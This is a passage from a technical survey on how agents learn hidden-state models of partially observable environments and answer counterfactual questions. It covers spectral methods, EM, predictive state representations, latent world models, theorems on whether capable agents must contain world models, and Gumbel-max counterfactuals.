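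T has an inverse only for some actions, which are called *full-rank*. Listening is full-rank, but opening a door is not, because it erases information about where the tiger was. Many robot actions are full-rank. If an action leads from each state to one intended state with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, the paper proves that it is full-rank unless p is 1/2 or 1. When p is 1/2, for example, an action that swaps two states leaves both equally likely, whichever one the robot started in.

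One kind of reading may not separate all the states. Suppose one sensor reads 1 with probability 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 in three states, and another with probability 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. Each sensor has the same probability in two of the states, but the sums 1.2, 1.6 and 0.9 are all different. The matrices for both sensors share the same P, so the algorithm can add them with random weights and find P from the eigenvectors of the sum, a step known as joint diagonalization. With random weights, states that differ on at least one sensor have zero probability of getting the same sum. Once the algorithm has P, it can recover the transitions of every action, including those, like opening a door, that didn't help find P.

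Earlier spectral methods treated each action separately. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar, 2016) extended the approach from hidden Markov models to POMDPs, but its method requires every action to be full-rank and every state to have its own distribution of readings. The Tiger problem meets neither requirement, because opening a door is not full-rank and the sound that follows is uninformative.

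Aliased states remain a difficulty because they produce a repeated eigenvalue, and any blend of their eigenvectors is equally valid. The algorithm can still rescale the result so that the total for each group of aliased states is correct. For example, if the true belief is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and the last two states are aliased, it might return (0.3, 0.9, −0.2), where the pair's total of 0.7 is correct but its individual values are meaningless.

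The algorithm forms these groups using only readings from full-rank actions. For example, an agent might be able to test a fuse only by blowing it. The test perfectly distinguishes a good fuse from a blown one, but it leaves every fuse blown, so it isn't full-rank. If no other action gives different readings for good and blown fuses, the algorithm puts the two states in the same group.

### What the experiments found

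The paper tested the method on the Tiger problem, on a maze where an early sign shows which way to turn later, and on versions of the float-and-reset problem with three and four states. Each result is an average over 100 runs with different random seeds. For comparison, the paper also learned a PSR and ran EM on the same data, giving EM the number of states that the spectral method had found.

The spectral method's observation probabilities approached the true ones as data accumulated. A standard planner earned about the same reward with the true POMDP, the PSR and the learned POMDP. EM consistently converged to models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong matrices.

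EM can learn the wrong matrices and still seem to predict well, either because different matrices predict equally well or because its prediction errors are too small to notice. The first may happen when states are aliased, as with the pair of floating POMDPs. In the Tiger problem, the only two-state models that predict perfectly are the true one and its relabeled copy, so if EM's matrices were wrong there too, its predictions must have been slightly off.

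Neither case matters much for an agent that only predicts, but both matter for one that answers counterfactual questions. The floating POMDPs make the same predictions, so EM cannot distinguish between them, but they answer the hindsight question differently. The agent's answer therefore depends on EM's initial guess. A good record of predictions would not reveal this, but comparing runs from different starting points might. If several runs reach nearly the same likelihood but give different counterfactual answers, the data do not determine the answer. If the runs agree, the data may still not determine it, because the starting points may have been too similar.

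The spectral method has an advantage here, because it marks the states it can't separate. Its weak point is the number of states. With finite data, chance errors give the table a higher rank than it should have, so the program has to ignore components below some threshold. The paper varied this threshold for mazes of different sizes, using ten million turns of data. With the largest tables it tried, the average estimates were:

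| True number of states | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 14 | 9 | 20 | 20 |

The program allowed at most twenty states. A threshold of 0.01 works well up to ten states, but someone who didn't know the true number would have had no obvious reason to choose it. An estimate that is too low merges states that behave differently, so answers to counterfactual questions that depend on the difference will be wrong.

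The tables also grow quickly. With three actions and two observations, there are 6 possible pasts of one turn, 1,296 of four turns and 46,656 of six. In the Tiger problem, the program took about 16 seconds to fill the table and a few hundredths of a second for everything after that, while EM took about 4 seconds in total. In the four-state float-and-reset problem, EM was slower, taking about 350 seconds compared with 83 for the program.

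### When a PSR is enough

An agent that only needs to predict observations, or to plan for a reward that was in its data, can use the PSR without the change of basis. This avoids an extra source of error, because estimating the eigenvectors accurately takes more data than estimating the PSR.

A PSR is less useful if the goal changes. The paper illustrates this with a hallway of three positions, where a designer decides, after the model has been learned, that the robot should go to the middle. A robot in the middle gets each of two readings half the time. If the robot's position is unknown, each reading is also equally likely, because the probabilities at the two ends average out. Rewarding certain readings therefore can't distinguish being in the middle from having an unknown position, and the planner wasted turns on resets. With the learned POMDP, the designer could reward the hidden state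 for the middle directly, which worked once there were enough data. In a second hallway, where the middle had distinctive readings, rewarding readings worked better when data were scarce.

Questions about a past hidden state also need more than a PSR. In the Tiger problem, a PSR predicts the outcome of opening each door but doesn't represent that both outcomes depend on where the same tiger is. After opening one door, the agent has to convert the PSR's earlier state into a belief about the tiger's location, update that belief with the reward it received, and then estimate the reward it would have received from the other door. It can do this if it has recovered P, but if the relevant states are aliased, it can recover only their combined probability.

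### Changing policies and calibrated sensors

Standard spectral methods need all their data to come from one policy, so an agent that improves as it learns can't use its old data after it changes policy. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had the agent keep a fixed policy for a whole episode, estimate the model from that episode, and then choose a new policy. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) called the use of data from adaptive policies an open problem.

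Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2025) solved this problem in *Spectral Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward POMDPs*. Their method, Mixed Spectral Estimation, combines data from several policies, including policies that act on the agent's belief, and has guarantees for finite data. It also lowers the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Over T turns, regret grows roughly as √T, compared with roughly T^(2/3) for the 2021 algorithm. For a million turns, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhang and colleagues note that the method still requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The joint diagonalization algorithm can handle some POMDPs with fewer observations than states, but it has no guarantee for finite data.

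Sometimes engineers can measure a sensor's errors in advance by testing it on known cases. The agent then has to learn only the transitions, which is much easier. If it knows that reports are correct 85% of the time, and it hears "left" 64% of the time after some action, the tiger must be on the left 70% of the time, because 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.64. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) presents two learning algorithms for this setting. Unlike the older spectral methods it compares them with, they don't need invertible transitions, so they still work when an action erases the state. Knowing the sensor's errors doesn't help the agent tell aliased states apart, however, because those states produce identical readings.

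### Keeping several models

The methods described so far each return a single model. A Bayesian agent keeps many models, each with a probability, and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Suppose it gives equal weight to two models of the Tiger problem, in which listening is 85% and 65% accurate respectively, and then hears two reports that agree. Agreement has a probability of 0.745 under the first model and 0.545 under the second, so the weight of the first rises from 50% to 58%.

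*Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues, 2012) used this approach to avoid fixing the number of states. Its infinite POMDP assumes infinitely many hidden states, most of them very unlikely. The model divides probability among the states as if repeatedly breaking a stick of length 1. The first state gets a random piece, the second gets a random piece of what is left, and so on, so later states tend to get very little. The agent works only with the states it believes it has visited and combines the rest into one catch-all state. In the experiments, the agent kept ten sampled models and drew new ones after every 100 turns.

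In one test, a version of the Tiger problem, the reward was always behind one of two doors for the first 750 turns, and after that it could also be behind a third. The agent's rewards dipped, then recovered as it added states to its models. In a six-position corridor, the agent began with one state for each end and a single state for everything between them, and later learned to distinguish all six positions.

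Doshi-Velez and colleagues also compared methods on 12 standard problems with between 2 and 896 states. The infinite POMDP did about as well as a Bayesian method that was given the true number of states. EM was also given the number but often did worse. In the Tiger problem, EM got stuck on models that led the agent never to open a door, and changing how the agent explored did not help. Every method performed poorly on the largest problems.

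Newer Bayesian methods have stronger theoretical support. Zhang and colleagues mention one from 2022 that has guarantees for known sensors, although in general these guarantees depend on the assumption that the agent's estimates of the model and the state become accurate.

A set of models is useful for counterfactual questions because the agent can answer the question with each model and see how much the answers differ. But Bayes' rule changes the relative weight of two models only when they make different predictions. The floating POMDPs all make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change, however much data the agent collects. If the agent starts with equal weight on every value of q from 5/6 to 5/4, its answer to the hindsight question will always average 0.474, and a different prior would give a different average.

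The sampled models may also be more alike than they should be. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that theirs mostly made similar predictions, even after they restarted the sampler several times. They could not tell whether the data had narrowed the possibilities or the sampler had missed some. They also warn against treating the hidden states as real. In a corridor that split into identical upper and lower branches, the agent never gave the branches separate states. This did not reduce its rewards, but an agent can't use such a model to answer questions about what would have happened on the other branch.

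### Deterministic systems

If a system involves no chance, an agent can learn its hidden states exactly by treating two histories as the same state whenever they lead to the same observations under all future actions. For example, a lamp might have a button that switches it from off to low to high and back to off, and a sensor that registers only whether the lamp is on.

| History | Reading now | After one more press | After two more presses |
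|---|---|---|---|
| no presses | off | on | on |
| one press | on | on | off |
| two presses | on | off | on |
| three presses | off | on | on |

The first and last rows are the same, so there are three states. The low and high states give the same reading now but different readings after the next press. The table is a small Hankel matrix, but the number of states comes from checking which rows are identical instead of from the matrix's rank.

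In 1993 Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how an agent can learn such a machine without being able to reset it, if a teacher occasionally points out wrong predictions. They used a *homing sequence*, a series of actions whose observations always reveal the machine's final state. For example, pressing the lamp's button twice is a homing sequence. The readings "on, on" mean that the lamp is now on high, "on, off" that it is off, and "off, on" that it is on low.

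Once the agent has identified the machine and knows its state at the time in question, every counterfactual has a definite answer because there is no noise to infer or resample. But the exact method doesn't work with noisy sensors, because a single wrong reading can make two histories that lead to the same state appear to lead to different ones.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues tried a related Bayesian model that allows random observations. The agent moves between nodes, and the current node, the action and the observation together determine the next node. This model did worse than the infinite POMDP in all their experiments. Its nodes also summarize only what came before them, which is a drawback for hindsight. In the Tiger problem, the node reached after hearing the tiger once on the left stays the same whatever the agent later finds behind the right door. The model's estimate of the value of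 opening the left door would therefore stay at −83.5 even after the right door had given a reward of +10.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The agent only needs to predict, or to plan for a reward in its data | A PSR |
| No chance is involved and the readings are reliable | Grouping histories by their futures |
| Engineers have already measured the sensors' errors | A method that estimates only the transitions |
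| There are few states and a long record from a blind policy | The spectral method with joint diagonalization |
| The data come from several policies, and there are at least as many observations as states | Mixed Spectral Estimation |
| Data are scarce but an expert can describe the system | EM with pseudo-counts |
| Nobody knows the number of states, and the agent must act while it learns | The infinite POMDP |

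Combining a spectral method with Baum-Welch often helps. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers have obtained much better results by giving Baum-Welch a spectral estimate as its first guess. That estimate is probably near the truth, and Baum-Welch then makes fuller use of the data.

An agent that answers counterfactual questions should also keep the spectral method's list of aliased states. EM assigns each of these states definite transition probabilities even when the data don't support them, so an answer that depends on those probabilities is partly a guess. The spectral methods described here count how often each observation occurs, so they need a small set of possible observations. EM can also handle continuous readings, such as test results, if a simple distribution describes them in each state. An agent that learns from camera images or text usually needs a different kind of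 estimator.

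## Neural world models and language models as learners of hidden structure

There are too many possible camera images to list in a table, so agents that learn from images usually estimate hidden structure with a neural network. This network is often called a world model, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. The kind closest to a POMDP is a latent world model, which summarizes the history as a list of numbers and predicts how each action would change those numbers. The best-known agents that use one are the Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, which learn how to behave from futures simulated with the model.

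### How a latent world model learns

Todd Zhou and Daniel Zhang describe a typical design in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*. It has four parts:

- An encoder e turns each observation into a list of numbers.
- A recurrent network updates a running summary of the history, bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, e(oₜ)).
- From this summary and the latest observation, the model infers a latent state zₜ, in the form of a normal distribution.
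- A transition network predicts the next latent state from bₜ, zₜ and the action, before the next observation arrives.

Training penalizes two kinds of error. The first is the decoder's error in reconstructing the observation from the latent state, which trains the model to keep whatever affects the image. The second is the difference between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers after receiving the observation, which trains it to predict how actions change the environment. Most designs also predict rewards.

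The model plans by running forward on its own predictions. In Zhou and Zhang's experiments, it simulates 512 sequences of 12 actions, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again.

The summary bₜ serves as a belief, but none of its 200 numbers in these experiments is the probability of a particular state. Training does not use the true hidden states, so the network can learn any encoding that predicts well. As with the classical estimators, good predictions therefore do not show that the model has the right hidden structure.

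A model can lose information that the agent needs and still predict well. Suppose a model of the Tiger problem keeps only the latest report. If it always predicts that the third report will match the second, it will be right 74.5% of the time. An agent with the exact belief is right 82.9% of the time when the first two reports agree and 50% of the time when they disagree, which also averages 74.5%. Log loss, which also reflects how confident each prediction was, differs only slightly (0.57 for the one-report model and 0.52 for the exact one). But an agent that plans with the one-report model will never open a door, because its belief that the tiger is on a given side never rises above 0.85.

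### Counterfactual collapse

Zhou and Zhang use the term *counterfactual collapse* for a related failure, in which a model predicts nearly the same latent future for two action sequences that have very different outcomes. In a maze of identical corridors, for example, turning left and turning right produce similar images for several steps but lead to different places. Training a model mainly to reconstruct images does little to keep the two predicted futures distinct.

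Their remedy, Counterfactual Latent World Models (CLWM), adds a contrastive training signal. From each starting point the model imagines 64 sequences of actions, and the simulator supplies the outcome of each. Training pulls imagined futures with the same outcome together and pushes those with different outcomes apart. For imagined future i, the loss is

−log [ Σ₊ exp(sim(i, j) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ₊,₋ exp(sim(i, j) ÷ τ) ]

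The upper sum is over futures j with the same outcome as future i, and the lower sum also includes those with different outcomes. The function "sim" measures similarity, and τ is 0.07. If there is one future of each kind, both with similarity 0.9 to future i, the loss is 0.69. If the similarity of the future with the different outcome drops to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.06.

It matters which futures the method pushes apart, so it selects pairs that start from the same belief, pairs that look alike but end differently, and pairs that reconstruct well but differ in predicted value.

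Zhou and Zhang tested the method on three simulated tasks. In Occluded Push, a robot arm has to push an object that may be hidden from view. Aliased Maze has corridors that look alike, and in Deferred Kitchen early actions determine whether later steps are possible. They trained every model with five random seeds and tested it on 100 episodes:

| Model | Push: success | Push: separability | Maze: success | Maze: separability | Kitchen: return | Kitchen: exploitation |
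|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 47.8% | 0.61 | 52.4% | 0.58 | 43.2 | 31.5% |
| With reward and value prediction | 55.6% | 0.66 | 58.1% | 0.63 | 51.7 | 24.8% |
| With an ordinary contrastive signal | 58.4% | 0.70 | 61.5% | 0.68 | 53.9 | 22.7% |
| Dreamer-style | 62.9% | 0.69 | 65.7% | 0.67 | 59.4 | 20.9% |
| TD-MPC-style (plans by predicted value, with no decoder) | 65.1% | 0.71 | 67.3% | 0.70 | 62.8 | 18.4% |
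| CLWM | 74.6% | 0.84 | 78.9% | 0.86 | 72.3 | 9.7% |

Exploitation is the share of failures in which the planner chose a future that the model wrongly rated highly. Separability is the chance that two imagined futures with different outcomes are further apart than two with the same outcome, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

CLWM's gains are several times larger than the variation between seeds. Much of the improvement came from the pairs that look alike but end differently. Without them, success fell to 67.5% in Occluded Push and 69.1% in the maze. When Zhou and Zhang made the corridors harder to tell apart, CLWM still did best, with 66% success against 55% for the TD-MPC-style model. Both models' success rates had fallen by a similar proportion, so CLWM was hardly more resistant to aliasing.

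An important weakness of the comparison is that only CLWM received outcome labels from the simulator's true state, such as the position of the hidden object or the agent's cell in the maze. A version of CLWM that had the labels but chose its contrasting futures at random reached only 68.1% and 70.6%, which suggests that the labels alone do not explain the gain. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the proper test would give a baseline the same labels, and they have not yet run it. A robot outside a simulator would have to get its labels from object trackers, touch sensors or people.

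They also propose checking any model's separability before a planner relies on the model. Across the five baselines, the correlation between separability and success was 0.94 in Occluded Push and 0.95 in the maze. But with only five models, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.94 runs from about 0.34 to almost 1.

Despite its name, the method answers interventional questions, because it starts from the current belief and predicts what each action would lead to. In the Tiger problem, it could learn that opening the left door after hearing "left" once gives an average reward of −83.5. It has no step that would revise this to −100 after the agent opened the right door and received +10. Zhou and Zhang don't claim that the model identifies the true hidden structure, and say that it needs only the distinctions that planning uses.

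CLWM's training data includes several sequences of actions run from the same saved state. This is a form of rewinding, which can distinguish observationally equivalent environments, but CLWM uses the results only to decide which imagined futures to keep apart.

### Must a capable agent have a model of its environment?

Several theorems approach the problem from the other direction. They assume that an agent acts well and work out what it must have learned.

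*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent still makes good decisions after its environment changes, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example of how to reconstruct the model.

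An agent has to guess whether A is 0 or 1, and A may depend on another variable, B. The agent guesses 0 if someone sets B to 0, and 1 if someone sets A itself to 1. Suppose it knows that B will be set to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise A will be set to 1. A will then be 0 with probability q × P(A = 0 | B = 0), so the best guess switches when this product reaches one half. If the agent switches at q = 5/7, then P(A = 0 | B = 0) must be 0.7. A similar test with B set to 1 gives 0.1, which shows that B affects A.

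Richens and Everitt's theorem requires the agent to cope with every mixture of such changes to every variable that matters, including those it can't observe, though the agent is told which change has occurred. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the environment, and it covers all interventional questions about the variables that affect the agent's reward. But it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes most POMDPs.

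Ceriscioli and Mohan remove that last assumption and apply the method to POMDPs, where it recovers the transition model, but they require the agent's decisions to be exactly optimal under every change. Whoever reconstructs the model must know the reward function, what all the variables are, including the hidden ones, and how an action affects other variables within the same turn. The agent must also observe certain variables without error, so a noisy sensor reading must be treated as a separate variable. If several agents share an environment, one agent that meets these conditions is enough to recover the whole model and work out the best policies for the others. The method would be slow in practice because its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

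In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. Suppose a robot can try a risky move 50 times. It succeeds if it begins with action L and the move works at most 20 times, or if it begins with action R and the move works more than 20 times. Its first action shows which result it considers more likely. An observer can repeat the test with other thresholds to find where the robot switches actions, and so estimate how often the move works.

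For an agent that can achieve goals with up to n steps in sequence, and whose chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in this estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where p is the true probability. If p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not know the transition probabilities at all, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover them from its behaviour.

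Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a finite environment in which the agent can see the whole state. They left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

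### The same question when the state is hidden

Two papers from 2026 answer that question differently because they give the agent different kinds of goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the transition probabilities can be recovered even if the agent sometimes acts at random, provided the failure rate δ is below one half.

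The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. If they referred only to observations, the agent would not always need to know the hidden structure. In the Tiger problem, a hidden-state goal might be that the tiger ends up on the left after at most 10 of the next 20 door openings. An agent that knew how the tiger moves could choose well between this goal and its opposite without ever detecting where the tiger is. Cifuentes points out that it could also achieve the goal without knowing that it had done so. An agent that learned from feedback on such goals would therefore need an outside source with access to the hidden states to report whether it had succeeded, much as the simulator does for CLWM.

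*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses only observations. The agent bets on whether some result will follow a given sequence of actions. If it bets well on average, its memory must distinguish histories that call for opposite bets.

The forgetful model of the Tiger problem shows why. After "right, right, left", the chance that the next report is "left" is 25.5%. After "right, left, left", it is 74.5%. An agent that remembers only the last report has to bet the same way in both cases, so it bets wrongly in one of them. Its chance of winning that bet is 66% lower than with the right bet, so its average loss over the two histories is 33%. Randomizing its bets would not help, because any gain on one history would be offset by an equal loss on the other.

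A simple bet shows only whether the agent thinks a result is more likely than not. To find the probability itself, someone can offer the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary those odds. Ten such lotteries would be enough to estimate an ideal agent's probabilities to within about 0.05 on average. With enough such bets, and under further conditions, one can recover a complete predictive state representation (PSR).

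Even a complete predictive state representation (PSR) does not determine the hidden transitions. An agent would make the same bets in the two floating POMDPs, so nobody could tell from its success which one it had learned.

| Theorem | What the agent must do well | Main assumptions | What can be recovered from its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Decide after any change to the environment | Its decisions do not affect the environment | A causal model that answers interventional questions |
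| Ceriscioli and Mohan | The same, when its decisions do affect the environment | Exactly optimal decisions, known variables and rewards | The same, including a POMDP's transition model |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieve long sequences of goals | It sees the whole state | An approximate transition model |
| Cifuentes | Achieve long sequences of goals about hidden states | It succeeds more than half as often as the best policy | An approximate transition model for the hidden states |
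| Nayebi | Bet on future observations | The bets include enough that are not close to even | Predictions, and under further conditions a PSR |

Ceriscioli and Mohan's result would be enough to answer fresh-noise counterfactuals, and so would Cifuentes's if the observation model were also known. Both reconstructions require naming the hidden variables in advance. None of the theorems covers same-noise counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities do not generally determine how the outcomes of two different actions are linked, which agrees with the causal hierarchy theorem.

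### Belief states inside networks

Researchers can also look inside a network to see what it has learned. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. They knew the process, so they could calculate the correct belief about its hidden state after every sequence. They then looked for a linear formula to convert the network's 64 internal values at each position into that belief.

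When plotted in a triangle, the beliefs that the formula read from the network formed nearly the same fractal as the correct beliefs. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers matched sequences with the wrong beliefs, the fractal disappeared.

In a second process, several of the 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions further ahead. The network represented these beliefs differently too, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched differences between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

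These networks only watched sequences and took no actions. Also, a linear formula that fits well shows that a network has the information in a belief, but not which of the equivalent hidden structures that belief is about. The beliefs in the two floating POMDPs are related by a matrix, so if one linear formula converts a network's internal values into beliefs about the first POMDP, another will convert them equally well into beliefs about the second.

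An environment may have no ordinary hidden states for a network to find. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and an older kind of recurrent network on sequences that no process with finitely many hidden states can generate. A compact model borrowed from the mathematics of quantum theory can generate them. Although the networks ran on ordinary computers, their internal values matched the compact model better than they matched an approximation with ordinary hidden states. In this respect the networks resembled PSRs.

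Networks also tend to represent the world as separate parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five independent processes into single symbols, so that nothing in the data marked the parts. Tracking the five processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10 in total. During training, the network's representation settled at about 10 dimensions. When the researchers linked the processes, the network at first still treated them as separate, which made its predictions less accurate, and it added the links gradually. This correction depends on the links affecting predictions, so training would not push a network to learn links that matter only to counterfactuals, such as the one between the two scratch cards in a pair.

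Ordinary training does not guarantee a good belief state, so some researchers train for one directly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes having a transformer also predict its own next internal state. The aim is for the internal state to summarize everything in the history that is relevant to the future, which is again a goal about prediction.

### Good predictors with the wrong structure

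A network may contain the right information and still not use it when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. The formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the set of solar systems tested.

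The orbit of a light planet reveals almost nothing about its mass, which affects the force. But the mass stays the same throughout an orbit, so the positions were enough to work out the direction of the force and how its strength varied. The model could predict orbits without working these out, just as Kepler described orbits accurately before Newton explained them.

Richens and Everitt describe how Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found the state of the board represented inside it. When Li's group altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues found that when networks trained on Othello learned new tasks from a few examples, they tended to treat positions with the same legal moves alike, even if the boards differed.

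Both findings can be true, because a network can contain a structure and use it for its original task without relying on it when it has to generalize. Counterfactual questions are closer to generalization than to the original task, since ordinary training records never include their answers. An agent that treated two Othello boards alike because they allowed the same next moves could answer wrongly when asked how the game would have gone after a different move.

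### Language models that write a POMDP

A language model can avoid some of these problems by writing the world model as code. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the parts of a POMDP as short programs that include random choices. Their system compares the programs' output with recorded data and returns the mismatches to the language model, which revises its code. They tested the method on classic small problems, simulated grid worlds and two search tasks with a real mobile robot. The method could outperform learning a table of probabilities, imitating demonstrations and asking the language model to plan directly.

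The language model supplies knowledge that the data lack. Its training text describes doors, sensors and hidden objects, so the model can propose a plausible structure from a few examples. People can read the program, and its hidden states have meaningful names. An engineer can save the program's random numbers and reuse them to answer counterfactual questions under the same noise.

However, the data test only the program's predictions. In the Tiger problem, a program in which the agent sometimes confuses left and right fits the data as well as one in which a clatter sometimes drowns out the tiger. The language model writes one or the other depending on what it has learned elsewhere. For a common type of sensor, that learning may include how the sensor actually works, but for an unfamiliar device the program is a guess that looks equally definite. An engineer could ask for several programs,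 keep all those that fit, and compare their counterfactual answers. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the answers are right, since the same language model wrote all the programs.

### Learning unfamiliar environments by acting

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an agent can work out unfamiliar environments. The agent plays a series of small games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

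An agent could hardly do well on the test without learning a good deal about what its actions do. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives some support for this, since the games require long sequences of steps, but it assumes success across all goals, which is a much stronger condition than a high score on a fixed set of games. The test does not measure whether the agent's idea of the rules is correct beyond the situations it met on the way to winning. It also does not include questions about whether a different move would have prevented a failed attempt. Because the games are software, the examiners could add such questions and find the answers by restoring the game to the moment before the move and trying the alternative.

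## Assuming or bounding the randomness

Even a perfect transition model doesn't determine how the same random draw would have turned out under another action. To answer such a counterfactual question, the agent can assume a particular noise model and get a single answer, or it can calculate the range of answers across all noise models consistent with the transition model.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes:

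| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose an agent acts and gets outcome 2. Suppose also that the noise is a single random number between 0 and 1 that determines the outcome, and that each outcome has an interval as long as its probability. If the intervals come in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that range belongs to outcome 3, so the counterfactual answer is certainly 3. If the programmer had listed outcome 4 before outcome 3, the range would belong to outcome 4, and the answer would certainly be 4.

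No data could show which order is right. The first answer is also strange, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of outcome 2.

### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition that rules out such answers, which they call *counterfactual stability*. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If the agent observed outcome i, the counterfactual outcome may be a different outcome j only if

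p′ⱼ ÷ pⱼ > p′ᵢ ÷ pᵢ.

The alternative action can change the outcome only to one whose probability it multiplies by a larger factor than it does the probability of the observed outcome. In the example, the factors for outcomes 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so an agent that observed outcome 2 can conclude that the alternative would have led to outcome 2 or outcome 4.

The *Gumbel-max* SCM always satisfies this condition. It gives every outcome its own random number from the Gumbel distribution, calculated as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u. It then adds the logarithm of each outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total occurs. This reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the Gumbel numbers stay the same and only the probabilities change. One possible draw for the example is:

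| Outcome | Gumbel number | Total under the action taken | Total under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | −1.02 | −∞ |
| 2 | 1.50 | **0.11** | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.53 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.77 | **0.15** |

Outcome 2 has the highest total under the action taken, and outcome 4 has the highest under the alternative. Outcome 3 could not have overtaken outcome 2 under any random draw, because switching to the alternative lowers outcome 3's total and leaves outcome 2's unchanged.

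The agent doesn't know the Gumbel numbers, only that they made outcome 2 win. It can sample many sets of numbers, discard those in which another outcome wins, and see what the rest lead to under the alternative. For the chance that the outcome stays the same, there is also a formula, which Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*. Both actions lead to outcome i with probability

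1 ÷ (1 + Σ max(pⱼ ÷ pᵢ, p′ⱼ ÷ p′ᵢ)),

where the sum is over the other outcomes. For outcome 2 this is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2), or 0.192. Dividing by 0.25, the probability of what the agent observed, gives 0.77. The alternative would therefore have led to outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and to outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

### What it was for

Oberst and Sontag wanted to help doctors check treatment policies that a program had learned from patient records. For yes-or-no outcomes, epidemiologists already had an assumption called monotonicity, under which a treatment that raises the overall recovery rate never prevents anyone's recovery. Oberst and Sontag knew of no equivalent for three or more outcomes, so they introduced counterfactual stability, which implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes.

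They tested the idea on simulated patients with sepsis. A program learned a policy from 1,000 records that left out the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Standard methods rated this policy above the one that had produced the records, although it was actually worse. Averaging over the counterfactuals gave an equally optimistic estimate. But the counterfactuals could also be used to identify individual patients, including the 10% of the sample who died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

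For this purpose, the counterfactual answers can be false as long as they lead an expert to the records worth reading. The model's mistake came from a missing part of the state, and no choice of noise model would have corrected it.

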